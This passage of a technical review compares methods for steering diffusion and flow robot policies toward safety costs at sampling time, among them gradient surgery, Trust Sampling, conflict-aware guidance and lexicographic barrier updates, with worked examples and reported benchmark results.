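The policy's clean-action estimate is reliable only for noisy actions like those in its training. According to *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025), when guidance moves the sample away from such inputs, the network predicts the noise poorly, the sampler follows that prediction to a state even less like the training data, and the errors compound as denoising continues. Lin and colleagues described the same feedback between a robot and its surroundings, but here it occurs while the policy samples a single action, before the robot moves.

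Here the policy's score becomes wrong, and so does any reward gradient computed from the resulting estimate. Yang and colleagues analysed a different problem, the drift that occurs when a strong safety force outweighs the score.

Du and Song run each denoising step several times before going on to the next noise level, a remedy they take from earlier work on steering policies through human input. Each repetition applies the policy's prediction again, which can help bring the sample back toward familiar states. They used four repetitions, which quadruples the number of network evaluations, and report that this allowed stronger guidance without making the trajectories incoherent.

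Their reward comes from a separate network that predicts image features of the scene after an action. The reward is high when the prediction resembles pictures of wanted outcomes and low when it resembles pictures of unwanted ones. The network takes the noisy action directly, and half of its training examples contained noisy actions. Without the noise in training, its ability to steer dropped sharply. Training on noisy actions removes the mismatch between training and use, but the network still averages over outcomes. When a noisy action is ambiguous, a network trained with squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, so it can blend an opened drawer with a flipped switch.

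In simulation, a robot faced a desk with drawers, switches, buttons and a sliding door. Steering raised the frequency of the chosen behaviour 8.7-fold, to an average of 70%. When Du and Song asked the policy to avoid certain behaviours, which is closer to a safety requirement, it avoided them almost perfectly and carried out others instead. A real arm choosing between two cups took the wanted one in 72.5% of trials.

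The evidence for the drift account is weaker. On a single task, turning on a switch, success rose with guidance strength and then fell once the guidance became unstable. More repetitions generally raised success at a strength of 3, about twice what Du and Song normally used. Both results fit the account, but they measure task success, not the error in the network's predictions, so they do not show whether compounding errors or overly strong guidance caused the failures.

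### Learning the exact term

Lu and colleagues avoid both shortcuts by training a network f to supply the exact term. They take K finished actions for the same situation, add noise of the same level to each, and have the network score the noisy versions. Training matches two sets of proportions. The target for action i is

exp(r(aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(aⱼ)),

and the network's prediction is the same expression with its score of the noisy action in place of the reward. If one of four actions hits the obstacle and the others are safe, the targets are almost exactly 0, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. The comparison fixes the network's scores only up to a constant, which is enough, since guidance uses only their gradient. Lu and colleagues call the method contrastive energy prediction. They prove that a version without the denominator in the targets has the exact gradient at its optimum, given unlimited data and capacity.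 The version with the denominator trains more stably, and its bias shrinks as K grows.

A dataset of demonstrations usually contains only one action for each situation, so they generate all K actions from the policy. They tested the method on offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded behaviour and a learned estimate of future reward. On maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, it averaged 78.3, against 74.2 for the best earlier method. On walking and running tasks it scored 86.6, against 75.3 for Janner and colleagues' planner, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to exact guidance alone. In a two-dimensional example that compares the guidance terms more directly, the learned term did better than both shortcuts, most clearly at large weights, as expected from the small-weight argument.

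Later work has extended the idea without removing its main drawback. *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used contrastive training for policies that start from recorded data and continue to learn by acting, with separate networks for states, actions and next states. Yu and colleagues describe two other approaches. Guidance matching, from 2025, trains a network to output the guidance vector itself, but it needs a new network for each reward and samples from the tilted distribution, which are often unavailable. Other methods estimate the exact term by drawing many samples at run time. They require no training, but their estimates vary widely and each action takes much more computation. Yu and colleagues' own method uses a learned correction only where several rewards disagree.

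In the arm and box example, a network trained for one reward is of little use when someone moves the box. An engineer could train a network that takes the box's position as an input, but would have to anticipate the kinds of obstacle, which run-time steering was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Limiting guidance by trust in the estimate

A cheaper repair keeps the clean-action estimate but relies on it less when it is likely to be wrong. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion with Trust Sampling*, start from a bound for a single coordinate. Let f(a) = exp(−L(a)) for a cost L, and let m and M be the lowest and highest curvature of f. Then

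(m/2) · Var(a) ≤ E[f(a)] − f(E[a]) ≤ (M/2) · Var(a),

where the variance is over the finished actions still possible. The possible error therefore grows with the remaining uncertainty, which is usually greatest early in sampling.

At each noise level, their method takes several gradient steps of fixed length on the cost at the estimate, recomputing the estimate after each step. A schedule sets the maximum number of steps, for example none at the noisiest level and eight at the last. The method also stops early if the length of the network's predicted noise exceeds a limit. For a familiar input, the predicted noise should resemble a standard Gaussian vector, whose length is close to the square root of its number of coordinates. For their 256 × 256 colour images, this is about 443, and limits of 440 to 442 worked well.

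Starting with few gradient steps per noise level helped when computation was limited. In one test, methods restored images that had been shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, and were scored on the results' distance from real images (lower is better). With 600 network evaluations per image, a schedule rising from 0 to 4 steps scored 34.9, while a constant 2 steps scored 45.0. An earlier method that takes one step per level scored 64.7 with 1,000 evaluations. The choice of schedule made little difference with 1,000 evaluations.

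The early stop saved 10% to 20% of the evaluations on images but had no significant effect on human motion. It may also be a weak test for robot actions. In a chunk with 112 coordinates, the length of ordinary noise is about 10.6 and varies by about 0.7. A push of three standard deviations in the one coordinate that matters raises the length only to about 11.0, well within the normal range.

In a motion experiment, Huang and colleagues had a simulated figure follow a set path. Their method, Trust Sampling, had an average error of 2.6 cm, compared with 13 cm for the single-step method, but its movement was slightly less realistic. Another method, which averages the cost over 100 samples around the estimate, reached 0.6 cm on this task but did worse than Trust Sampling on the harder task of following set paths with a hand and a foot. They also tested obstacle avoidance, but judged it only by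 eye.

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared Trust Sampling with ordinary gradient guidance on robot tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs that were both safe and successful.

| Task | Unguided | Gradient guidance | Trust Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar navigation | 5.2 | 67.2 | 34.9 |
| Cube from a shelf | 3.3 | 32.0 | 53.3 |
| Arm among 10 spheres | 8.9 | 23.6 | 77.0 |
| Arm among 16 spheres | 0.8 | 4.7 | 38.7 |
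| Real arm, apple to plate | 10 | 25 | 20 |

Trust Sampling did much better than guidance among the spheres, where the policy was trained on demonstrations with the same obstacles, and on the shelf, where it used 1,104 network evaluations per run compared with 240 for guidance. It did worse on the planar task, where the demonstrations followed several distinct routes and the estimate is most likely to fall between modes. Guidance also had a separately tuned weight for each obstacle layout in that task. The difference on the real arm is one run in twenty. Limiting the number of steps reduces the damage from a bad estimate, but every step still follows the gradient at that estimate.

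### Conflicts that come from the estimate

An error in the estimate can make the two gradients appear to conflict when the policy is already avoiding the obstacle. Suppose the two modes are still at −1 and +1, but the obstacle covers 0 to 0.4, and the reward falls steadily from 0 at its edges to −10 in the middle. Halfway through sampling, a noisy action at 0.1 again has an estimate of 0.18. The nearest edge of the obstacle is at 0, so the reward gradient at the estimate points left. The policy's velocity points right, toward the mode at +1, so the cosine between the two is −1, the strongest possible conflict.

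Yet fewer than 2% of the finished actions still possible would hit the obstacle. The exact reward gradient also points left, but it is more than 10,000 times weaker than the gradient at the estimate. A sampler that prioritized safety would therefore overrule the policy to avoid a very unlikely collision. The opposite error is to miss a real conflict. When the only safe passage lies between the modes, the estimate is safe, so a penalty for leaving the passage has no gradient there, even though nearly every finished action would be unsafe.

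Even a genuine conflict at high noise may not last. Du and Song show how one action is denoised in a simple task where an agent moves to coloured squares. The agent is almost touching a yellow square, but guidance favours a blue one. In the early, noisy denoising steps, the policy and the guidance point in different directions, until their sum turns the action toward blue. In the later steps, both point toward blue.

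A negative cosine between the imitation and reward gradients early in sampling is therefore weak evidence that imitation and safety are incompatible. One way to check is to finish denoising the action several times without guidance, using fresh noise each time, and compute the reward gradient at each result. If the estimated final action collides but few of the finished actions do, most of the conflict comes from the estimate. This check requires several partial runs of the policy, so it is better suited to diagnosis than to every step on a moving robot.

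## Removing or separating conflicting gradients

When the two gradients really do oppose each other, an engineer can alter them before adding them. The best-known way of doing this is PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* introduced in 2020 for training one network on several tasks. If two gradients g and h have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that lies along the other:

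g′ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h

h′ = h − (h · g / ‖g‖²) · g

The update then follows g′ + h′. If the inner product is zero or positive, PCGrad adds the gradients unchanged.

If g = (1, 0) and h = (−1, 1), their inner product is −1. Their raw sum is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g, so following it doesn't improve the first objective. Surgery turns g into (0.5, 0.5) and h into (0, 1). The new sum is (0.5, 1.5), and a small step along it improves both objectives.

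The same holds for any two conflicting gradients at an angle φ below 180 degrees. The inner product of the repaired sum with g is ‖g‖² sin² φ, and with h it is ‖h‖² sin² φ, so neither objective gets worse to first order. The raw sum, by contrast, can worsen the objective with the shorter gradient. But sin² φ falls to zero as φ approaches 180 degrees. When the gradients are exactly opposite, g′ and h′ are both zero, whatever the original lengths, so the method makes no update.

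Expanding the formulas shows that surgery on two gradients is a weighted sum whose weights change from step to step:

g′ + h′ = (1 + |cos φ| · ‖h‖ / ‖g‖) · g + (1 + |cos φ| · ‖g‖ / ‖h‖) · h.

Gradient surgery gives the shorter gradient the larger weight, so it changes the direction of the update only when the two gradients differ in length. If they are equally long, the sum after surgery is the raw sum scaled up by a factor of up to two.

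For the arm beside the box, the imitation gradient was (−2, 1) and the reward gradient was (3, 1). The raw sum is (1, 2) and the repaired sum is (0.5, 3.5). Both raise the safety reward at the same first-order rate, but only the repaired sum also makes the action more plausible. However, it moves the arm only half as far to the right, and the calculation doesn't account for how far right the arm must go to clear the box.

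### Separating the updates during training

Gradient surgery has worked best during training. *IN-RIL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a robot policy with reinforcement learning while the policy continues to learn from demonstrations. It usually makes one imitation update after every 5 to 15 reinforcement updates, and it offers two ways to keep the two kinds of update from interfering with each other.

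Gradient surgery projects each gradient onto the set of directions that worsen neither objective. For two gradients, this gives the same vectors as PCGrad. Alternatively, the two gradients can update separate networks. The pretrained policy receives only imitation updates, and a small second network, trained only by reinforcement learning, adds a correction to each action.

On Transport, one of the harder manipulation tasks tested, a reinforcement learning algorithm called DPPO reached 89% success alone. Adding a weighted imitation loss lowered success to 41%, while interleaved updates with gradient surgery raised it to 95%. With a second algorithm, IDQL, interleaving raised success from 12% to 88%. The separate network raised success on a lamp-assembly task from 63% to 98%. The imitation updates did not help on an easier assembly task, where success was 95% without them and 94% with them.

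Most of these comparisons test interleaving and separation together. Gao and colleagues removed only the separation on two tasks, one for each design, and performance fell on both. Their rewards measured progress at the demonstrated task, so those rewards probably conflicted with imitation less than a new safety requirement would.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies gradient surgery to a reward and a safety cost. Its method, DRCORL, learns only from a fixed dataset. It first trains a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour in the dataset, then trains a simpler policy that produces an action in a single pass. One gradient raises this policy's predicted reward and another lowers its predicted cost. Both include the diffusion model's score, which pulls the policy toward actions like those in the dataset.

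DRCORL uses only the reward gradient when the predicted cost is well below the cost limit, and only the cost gradient when it is well above. Near the limit, it averages the two gradients, applying gradient surgery first if they conflict. To avoid underestimating the cost, it trains several cost predictors and adds a multiple of the spread of their predictions to the average.

On four simulated locomotion tasks, DRCORL kept its cost between 0% and 89% of the limit, with normalised rewards of 0.68 to 0.88. Plain imitation earned rewards of 0.76 to 0.99, but its cost was 4 to 19 times the limit. Of two methods that adjust the weight of a cost penalty during training, one exceeded the limit on three tasks and the other on two, although on one task both stayed within the limit and earned slightly more than DRCORL. The paper's main experiments do not isolate the effect of the gradient surgery,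 which may have mattered less than the switching rule or the cautious cost estimate.

### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Another option is to apply the two gradients in separate steps instead of adding them. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) alternate one imitation step with a block of safety steps. Each safety step uses a filter to find the safe action nearest to the network's current one, then updates the network to move its output toward that action. At run time, the trained network acts without the filter.

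They show that a penalty on the squared distance to the safe set biases training in the same way that the quadratic penalty on the arm's offset biased sampling. The network's actions settle outside the safe set, at a distance equal to the length of the imitation gradient divided by the penalty weight. With alternating steps, an engineer can bring the actions closer to the safe set by lengthening the safety block, without changing the imitation step.

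The supporting theorem assumes that each safety step moves the actions consistently toward the safe set. Under this assumption, the remaining violation on the training states shrinks by at least a constant factor with every step in the block. The assumption is reasonable when many states need correction. In a small control problem where about 70% of states needed it, policies from alternating training left the permitted range in at most 1% of episodes after 1,200 to 3,800 gradient steps. Penalty training needed 4,000 steps and a penalty weight of 1,000 to reach 1%.

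The main test used a simulated race car on an L-shaped track. The learner gradually took over the driving during training, and an expert controller supplied the correct action for each state the car reached, a procedure called DAgger. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

| Training method | Violating episodes | Lap time (s) |
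|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of a safety-filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Weighted penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Weighted penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Alternating, one safety step | 11.7% | 5.142 |
| Alternating, up to eight steps, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Alternating, up to eight steps, updated targets | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The full method had about one sixth as many violations as the best-weighted penalty, at nearly the same lap time. Separating the gradients alone accounts for little of this reduction, since taking one safety step per imitation step still left violations in 11.7% of episodes. Most of it came from longer blocks and from recomputing the nearest safe action before every safety step. The safety steps also had to be large enough. All the alternating runs in the table used a weight of 10, which here scales the size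 of a safety step. At the three weights of 1 or less, alternating training had violations in 12.7% of episodes, compared with 9.1% for the penalty.

The theorem's assumption fails in the racing experiment, so Cao and Borrelli do not credit the theorem for the result. In the safety steps, the filter intervened in only 6% to 7.5% of the states, and 88% to 95% of the change that each block made to the network's actions occurred in states that needed no correction.

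They trace the gain to the data instead. A policy trained from scratch by plain imitation had violations in 3.6% of episodes when trained on data from an alternating run, compared with 30.6% when trained on data from an imitation-only run. The safety steps changed where the car drove during training, and imitating the expert's actions in those places produced a safer policy. They did not repeat this test with data from the penalty runs. A sampler cannot benefit from this, because it collects no new data while it denoises an action.

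### Surgery inside the sampler

*Adapting Execution-Time Objectives for Multi-Robot Policies via Collaborative Flow Policy Guidance* (Jose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient surgery at each sampling step of a flow policy that controls a team of robots. The policy is trained with reinforcement learning rather than on demonstrations. At run time, a user can add objectives such as a speed limit or a minimum distance between robots.

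Each step makes two corrections. The first applies PCGrad to the gradients of the new objectives and combines the results. The second removes any part of this combined guidance that opposes the policy's velocity and leaves the velocity unchanged, so the guidance cannot reduce the sample's progress in the velocity's direction.

The second repair gives the policy priority over the new objectives, unlike methods that put safety first. Suppose the arm's velocity is (−2, 1) and the reward gradient is (3, 1). The repair changes the reward gradient to (1, 2), and adding the velocity gives (−1, 3). This step is perpendicular to the original reward gradient, so it doesn't improve safety to first order, although the unrepaired sum would have. If the reward gradient exactly opposed the velocity, the repair would remove the guidance entirely and the policy would continue toward the box.

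Protecting the velocity does not fully protect plausibility either. The velocity has to turn noise into a finished action, so it combines the score with the sample's current position. Guidance perpendicular to the velocity can therefore still point against the score and make the action less likely.

Jose and colleagues also state that the first repair worsens none of the new objectives locally, provided some direction avoids worsening any of them. This is true for two objectives, the number in each of their tests, but it can fail for three. If three unit gradients have a cosine of −0.3 with one another, removing the first one's component along the second, and then its component along the third, leaves it with an inner product of about −0.12 with the second. If the first gradient is instead much longer than the others, the combined step worsens the second objective.

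They tested the repairs on three simulated team tasks, each with its original goal and two added objectives. The table gives the percentage of episodes that met the goal and both objectives.

| Task | Guidance without repairs | Guidance with both repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating to separate goals | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Balancing and carrying a load | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| Gathering samples | 61.2 | 71.0 |

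Only the ten-point gain on the sample-gathering task was clearly larger than the variation between runs. In that task, the robots had to stay close together and avoid a forbidden zone while collecting samples. The test removed both repairs at once, so it does not show whether the gain came from reconciling the new objectives or from protecting the policy's velocity.

### Replacing the summed gradient where rewards disagree

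*Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance* contains a more direct test of PCGrad in sampling, along with an alternative to it. Yu and colleagues begin with a bound on how far guidance with several rewards misses its target. They measure the miss by the squared Wasserstein distance between the tilted distribution and the one that the sampler actually produces, which reflects how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. Up to constant factors, the bound is

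error ≲ A + G(G − 1) · μ² · ∫ E[1 − cos φ] dt + G · C,

where G is the number of rewards, μ is the length of each reward's gradient (which they assume to be about equal), and cos φ is the average cosine over all pairs of reward gradients. The integral runs over the sampling process.

Term A comes from the pairing between noise and finished actions. A flow model learns which noise leads to which action, and ordinary guidance assumes that this pairing stays the same when the target distribution changes. Term C covers errors in the clean-action estimate. The middle term, which is new, is zero for a single reward or for perfectly aligned gradients. It grows quickly with the number of rewards, and going from two rewards to four at the same average cosine multiplies it by six.

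Using several rewards can cause an error that one reward does not. The exact guidance for two rewards is the gradient of log E[exp(r₁ + r₂) | aₜ], which generally differs from the sum of the exact guidance for each. A noisy action may lead to many finished actions that satisfy the first reward and many that satisfy the second, but hardly any that satisfy both, and the sum does not account for this.

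However, the angle between the gradients is an imperfect sign of that error. If the policy is Gaussian and both rewards are linear, the sum is exact at every angle, including 180 degrees. The proof introduces the cosine by assuming that the exact guidance is as long as the sum of the individual gradients would be if they all pointed the same way. The middle term is therefore a reason to suspect the summed gradient where rewards disagree, but it does not measure that gradient's error.

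The method uses disagreement in this way, as a signal. At each step it computes a conflict score, equal to 1 minus the average cosine. The score is 0 for aligned gradients, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for two exactly opposite ones. The method converts it to a number c between 0 and 1 and blends two kinds of guidance:

guidance = (1 − c) · (summed reward gradient) + c · (gradient of a learned value network).

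The sampler mostly uses the ordinary sum of the separate gradients when the rewards agree. When they conflict, it mostly uses the learned term, which does not depend on that sum.

To train the value network, Yu and colleagues run the guided sampler many times and record the total reward of each finished action. The network learns to predict that reward from the intermediate noisy actions whose conflict score exceeds a threshold. Its targets come from finished actions, so they do not rely on the clean-action estimate. Training took about 10 minutes for the maze tasks and 20 minutes for the manipulation tasks.

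Confining the network to conflicts improved the results. In a test with two classifiers as rewards, samples satisfied the classifiers at an average rate of about 94% with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, but only 68.4% with a threshold of zero, when the network learned from nearly every noisy action.

### How PCGrad and the learned correction compare

The classifier test used a two-dimensional distribution with three modes, and one pair of target labels made the classifiers' gradients conflict. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of samples within two standard deviations of a mode with the right labels. Coverage was 71.7% for plain guidance, 75.2% for PCGrad and 93.8% for their method.

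The coverage score of 93.8% suggests that the samples bunch too closely around the modes, because a two-dimensional bell curve has only about 86% of its probability within two standard deviations of its centre. The two lower scores, however, show that many samples drifted away from every acceptable mode. The classifiers often wrongly gave those samples high probabilities for the target labels. Under plain guidance, the average probability they gave to the target labels was 89.6%.

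The robot tests combined two or more requirements that were absent from training. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task.

| Task | Plain guidance | PCGrad | Conflict-aware guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, two fixed obstacles | 16 | 27 | 79 |
| Maze, two added goals | 23 | 32 | 72 |
| Maze, two moving obstacles | 42 | 46 | 61 |
| Maze, one fixed and one moving obstacle | 12 | 18 | 36 |
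| Picking up a cube, two obstacles | 58 | 10 | 100 |
| Picking up a cube, added goals | 46 | 7 | 94 |
| Stacking cubes, two obstacles | 12 | 0 | 72 |
| Stacking cubes, obstacles and smooth motion | 9 | 0 | 61 |

PCGrad helped slightly in all four mazes but seriously hurt performance in all four manipulation tests. Without added requirements, the unguided policy had completed both manipulation tasks every time. Plain guidance removed much of that ability, and PCGrad removed most of what remained. PCGrad also raised the average number of violations per run in stacking with two obstacles from 1.2 to 1.5, while conflict-aware guidance reduced it to 0.1.

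With moving obstacles in the maze, more than half of the paths produced with the learned correction still hit the maze's own walls. GLASS-FKS, a sampling method that runs many candidates and favours the promising ones, completed every maze run but took about three times as long per sample. It scored only 32% on stacking with two obstacles, where precise placement matters.

Gradient surgery can also favor one objective over another. Yu and colleagues had an image model edit faces to show two traits at once, such as sad and angry, and scored how well the result matched each. Plain guidance scored 0.52 and 0.53, PCGrad 0.65 and 0.34, and the conflict-aware method 0.59 and 0.60. However, PCGrad preserved the person's identity better than plain guidance.

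### Why surgery suits weights better than actions

Yu and colleagues argue that the difference arises because later training steps can make up for an update that gradient surgery has weakened, whereas a sampler passes through each noise level only once and so has fewer chances to recover.

The path taken during training also matters little as long as it reaches good parameters, whereas every step of sampling affects how probable each finished action is. The plain sum of the reward gradients is the gradient of the total reward, and combining it with the policy's score targets the tilted distribution. Gradient surgery weights the gradients by amounts that vary from point to point, so the result is generally not the gradient of any function, and the sampler no longer targets the tilted distribution.

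Suppose the arm has to pass through a 20 cm gap between two obstacles, and each obstacle pushes it away with a strength of 1 divided by the distance in centimetres. At a point 5 cm from the right-hand obstacle, the pushes are 0.20 to the left and 0.07 to the right. Their sum, 0.13 to the left, moves the arm toward the middle of the gap. PCGrad cancels both pushes because they point in exactly opposite directions, so the arm stays dangerously close to the right-hand obstacle unless the policy moves it. This may partly explain why PCGrad failed in the tests with two obstacles, although Yu and colleagues did not examine those runs for this effect.

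When two training gradients are exactly opposite, no small change to the weights improves both losses, so stopping there is a reasonable compromise. But an action at which the imitation and reward gradients are exactly opposite can still be unsafe. In the one-dimensional example of the arm and the box, the imitation gradient points left and the reward gradient points right at every offset between 0 and the safety boundary. Gradient surgery would cancel both gradients throughout that range, so the final offset would depend on where the noise left it.

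Nothing reliably corrects a sample that has drifted during sampling. During training, later batches contain real demonstrations, and the imitation loss on them measures how far the network has moved away. During sampling, only the policy's own prediction can pull the sample back, and that prediction becomes less reliable as the sample drifts. Applying PCGrad between rewards does not strengthen this pull.

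### From conflicting rewards to a conflict with the policy

The conflict score leaves out the policy's own gradient, so with only one reward there is nothing to compare. In the tests with one classifier, the method trained no correction and performed like plain guidance. If a single box on the table forces the arm away from every motion the policy has learned, the score does not detect the conflict.

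The algebra of gradient surgery holds for any two vectors, so using it on a reward gradient and the policy's score should produce the same stall and the same change in the sampled distribution. The sizes of these effects may differ, because the maze and cube results come from particular combinations of rewards.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from handling conflict. PCGrad still computed its gradients at the clean-action estimate, whereas the value network learned from finished actions, so the methods differed in more than how they handled conflict. In a separate maze test, adding the learned term everywhere raised success by 5 points, and Yu and colleagues report a gain of 9 points from confining it to conflicts. This suggests that the conflict score helped in addition to the better estimates.

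An engineer could include the policy's score in the conflict measure, so that the correction switches on when a single penalty opposes the policy. Yu and colleagues did not test this. The correction could also switch on unnecessarily, because the two gradients cancel at the peaks of the tilted distribution, where the action may be both safe and plausible.

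## Putting safety first in each update

Gradient surgery gives the two gradients equal priority, so it can't put safety first. An engineer can do that by solving a small constrained problem at each update. The solution is the direction closest to the one the engineer would otherwise choose, among all those that improve the safety objective at a required rate.

Let c(a) be the safety cost and f(a) a less important cost, such as the distance a robot drives across a lawn. Each update moves the action by −η · d, where η is a small step size and d solves

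minimise ½‖d − ∇f‖² subject to ∇c · d ≥ ψ.

Without the constraint, d would equal ∇f and the update would be ordinary gradient descent on f. The step lowers the safety cost by about η · (∇c · d), so ψ is the smallest acceptable decrease per unit of step size. Gong, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, developed the method for training networks with two losses and called it dynamic barrier gradient descent. The solution is

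d = ∇f + λ · ∇c, with λ = max((ψ − ∇f · ∇c) / ‖∇c‖², 0).

This is still a weighted sum, but the weight λ now depends on the two gradients at the current point. λ is zero when descent on f already lowers the safety cost fast enough. Otherwise, λ is the smallest weight that meets the requirement.

If ∇f = (1, 0), ∇c = (−1, 1) and the required decrease is 0.5, the inner product is −1 and ‖∇c‖² is 2, so λ = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and d = (0.25, 0.75). A step along −d lowers both f and the safety cost c. Gradient surgery on the same two vectors gave (0.5, 1.5), which happens to point in the same direction and is twice as long. If the required decrease is 2 instead, λ rises to 1.5 and d becomes (−0.5, 1.5). The step then raises f to lower c faster, which surgery on two gradients never does.

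The methods differ most when the gradients are exactly opposite. With ∇c = (−1, 0) and a required decrease of 0.5, λ is 1.5 and d is (−0.5, 0). The safety cost still falls at the required rate, but f worsens. Gradient surgery would instead cancel both gradients and stall.

Gong and colleagues recommend a required decrease that changes from point to point. For a cost whose lowest value is zero, it is

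ψ = min(α · c, β · ‖∇c‖²),

with both constants normally set to 1. The first term makes the requirement larger when the action is further from safe, and removes it once the cost reaches zero. The second term prevents the requirement from exceeding what the local slope can deliver. When the second term is the smaller one and the gradients conflict, the formula removes the part of ∇f that opposes safety and then adds β · ∇c. In effect, this is gradient surgery on the less important gradient only, followed by a step toward safety.

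### What a fixed weight cannot express

Strict priority means minimising f only among the actions that minimise c. If c is smooth, its gradient is zero at those actions, so no finite multiple of ∇c can balance ∇f there. The quadratic penalty on the arm's offset had this problem, so no finite weight brought the arm all the way to the safety boundary.

A weighted sum can also fail when its weight is right. Suppose a point a on a line should get as close as possible to 1 without passing 0.5, and an engineer measures its distances from 1 and 0 by their square roots, √(1 − a) and √a. The right answer is 0.5, and the weight that balances the two gradients there is 1. But √(1 − a) + √a reaches its maximum at 0.5, so gradient descent moves away from that point to 0 or 1. Gong and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that their method finds the right point where the weighted sum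 can't.

They prove that, with infinitely small steps, the amount by which c exceeds a chosen limit never increases, and an action within the limit stays there. Reaching the limit requires a nonzero safety gradient everywhere outside it. Otherwise, the action can settle at an unsafe local minimum of the cost. Any error in the safety gradient also affects the update. For example, the slope is zero at the centre of a symmetric obstacle, so the update there follows ∇f alone.

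### Ranking kerbs above lawns

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, by Yixuan Jia and Jonathan How, applies this update to the example of a delivery robot that must avoid kerbs first and lawns second. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. For the robot, the first cost measures whether it can physically cross the ground ahead, and the second measures driving on grass.

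The policy, NavDP, is a pretrained diffusion model that proposes 16 short paths at a time from camera images. After the last denoising step, the method refines each path with 15 barrier updates. It then selects a path using the same order of priority. It first keeps the paths whose ground is nearly as passable as the best candidate's. Among those, it keeps the paths that cross nearly the least lawn, and then the ones that make the most progress. From the paths that remain, it picks the one with the best quality estimate from NavDP.

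The test was 60 simulated deliveries in a residential town, to addresses Jia and How chose to create conflicts. The straight line to the door crossed a lawn in 55 cases and a step of at least 10 cm in 43, but every delivery had a route entirely on pavement. The table gives averages over three runs of the 60 deliveries.

| Method | Successes | Metres on lawn | Deliveries off the lawn | Stuck at a step | Metres driven |
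|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Ranked selection only | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sum, three settings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Barrier updates and selection | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The barrier method did better on both measures but drove about 9 m further per delivery. Most of the reduction in lawn driving came from changing the paths, since selection alone could only choose among paths the policy had already proposed. The three weighted sums were the best of 12 settings that Jia and How tried on seven deliveries, the same ones they used to tune their own method. A wider search might have found a better weight, but that weight would have had to more than halve the distance driven on grass to match the barrier method.

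Twelve of the barrier method's 180 deliveries failed. In three, the simulator trapped the robot at its starting point, and in six the goal was behind the robot, where NavDP cannot represent it correctly. In the other three, which show a limit of local steering, the robot moved into an area where both costs were low, and the only way on was back over a kerb it couldn't climb.

### When a tuned weight is enough

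On LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks, a tuned weighted sum did as well as the barrier, and Jia and How do not claim an advantage for the barrier there. The policy was π₀, a large pretrained flow-matching model, and the robot had to carry objects without hitting anything while keeping them away from certain items. It succeeded 72% of the time without steering, 78% with the weighted sum and 81% with the barrier. The carried object's path through the region it should have avoided was 0.408 m long without steering, 0.348 m with the weighted sum and 0.355 m with the barrier.

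The paper attributes the difference between the two tests to the range of the costs. Lawn cost varies too much between deliveries for a single weight to preserve the ranking reliably. The manipulation tasks are short and their costs stay within a narrower range, so one weight can work for all of them, though an engineer still has to find it.

To measure how hard that is, Jia and How used an obstacle task from D3IL, a benchmark for imitation learning. An arm pushes a rod through three rows of fixed cylinders, and the second-ranked cost favors a particular gap in each row. Moving toward the favored gap often means moving toward a cylinder, so the two gradients oppose each other. With a fixed weight, the success rate was 35% at 0.001, 45% at 0.01, 100% at 1, and 90% at every tested value from 10 to 1,000. At the large weights, the arm also mostly stopped using the favored gaps. The barrier method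 reached 100% success for every tested α from 0.1 to 1,000.

Part of that stability comes from the formula, because once α is large, β · ‖∇c‖² is the smaller term and further increases in α change nothing. The sweep did not vary β, so it doesn't show how much tuning β needs. At α = 0, the update only prevents the safety cost from rising, and success was 75%, compared with 35% for a weighted sum with no safety term. Requiring an actual decrease accounts for the remaining 25 points.

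The best fixed weight also changed with the step size. With a weight of 1, 100% of runs succeeded at a step size of 8 but only 55.6% at a step size of 32, where a weight of 0.1 reached 73.3%. With α fixed at 0.25, the barrier reached 100% at a step size of 8 and 75.0% at 32.

Weights are harder to tune when there are more ranks. In a two-dimensional example that ranked walls above lawn and lawn above path length, only 5 of 20 pairs of weights avoided every wall. Weights of 30 for walls and 3 for lawn worked as well as the barrier, but raising the lawn weight to 10 sent the path into a wall in 189 of 200 episodes. If the conditions for several ranks conflict, the general method meets the higher-ranked ones as well as it can before relaxing a lower-ranked one.

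### Where the policy comes in

Both ranked costs in these experiments are requirements that an operator adds at run time, and the policy's imitation gradient does not appear in the constrained problem. The policy affects the result through the unchanged sampler that produces the paths and, in the delivery test, through NavDP's estimate of path quality, which is used only to choose among the paths left at the end of the selection. The experiments therefore test priority between two added costs, and provide less evidence about priority between safety and imitation.

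The policy can still oppose the steering between updates. Jia and How found that when they steered early in sampling, later denoising steps partly undid the changes, so they steered the delivery robot only after the last step. Nothing then pulls the path back toward the demonstrations. The method restrains the edits somewhat by moving seven control points of a smooth curve, each by at most 15 cm per update, but over 15 updates a control point could in principle move more than 2 m. Jia and How did not measure how probable the edited paths were under the policy.

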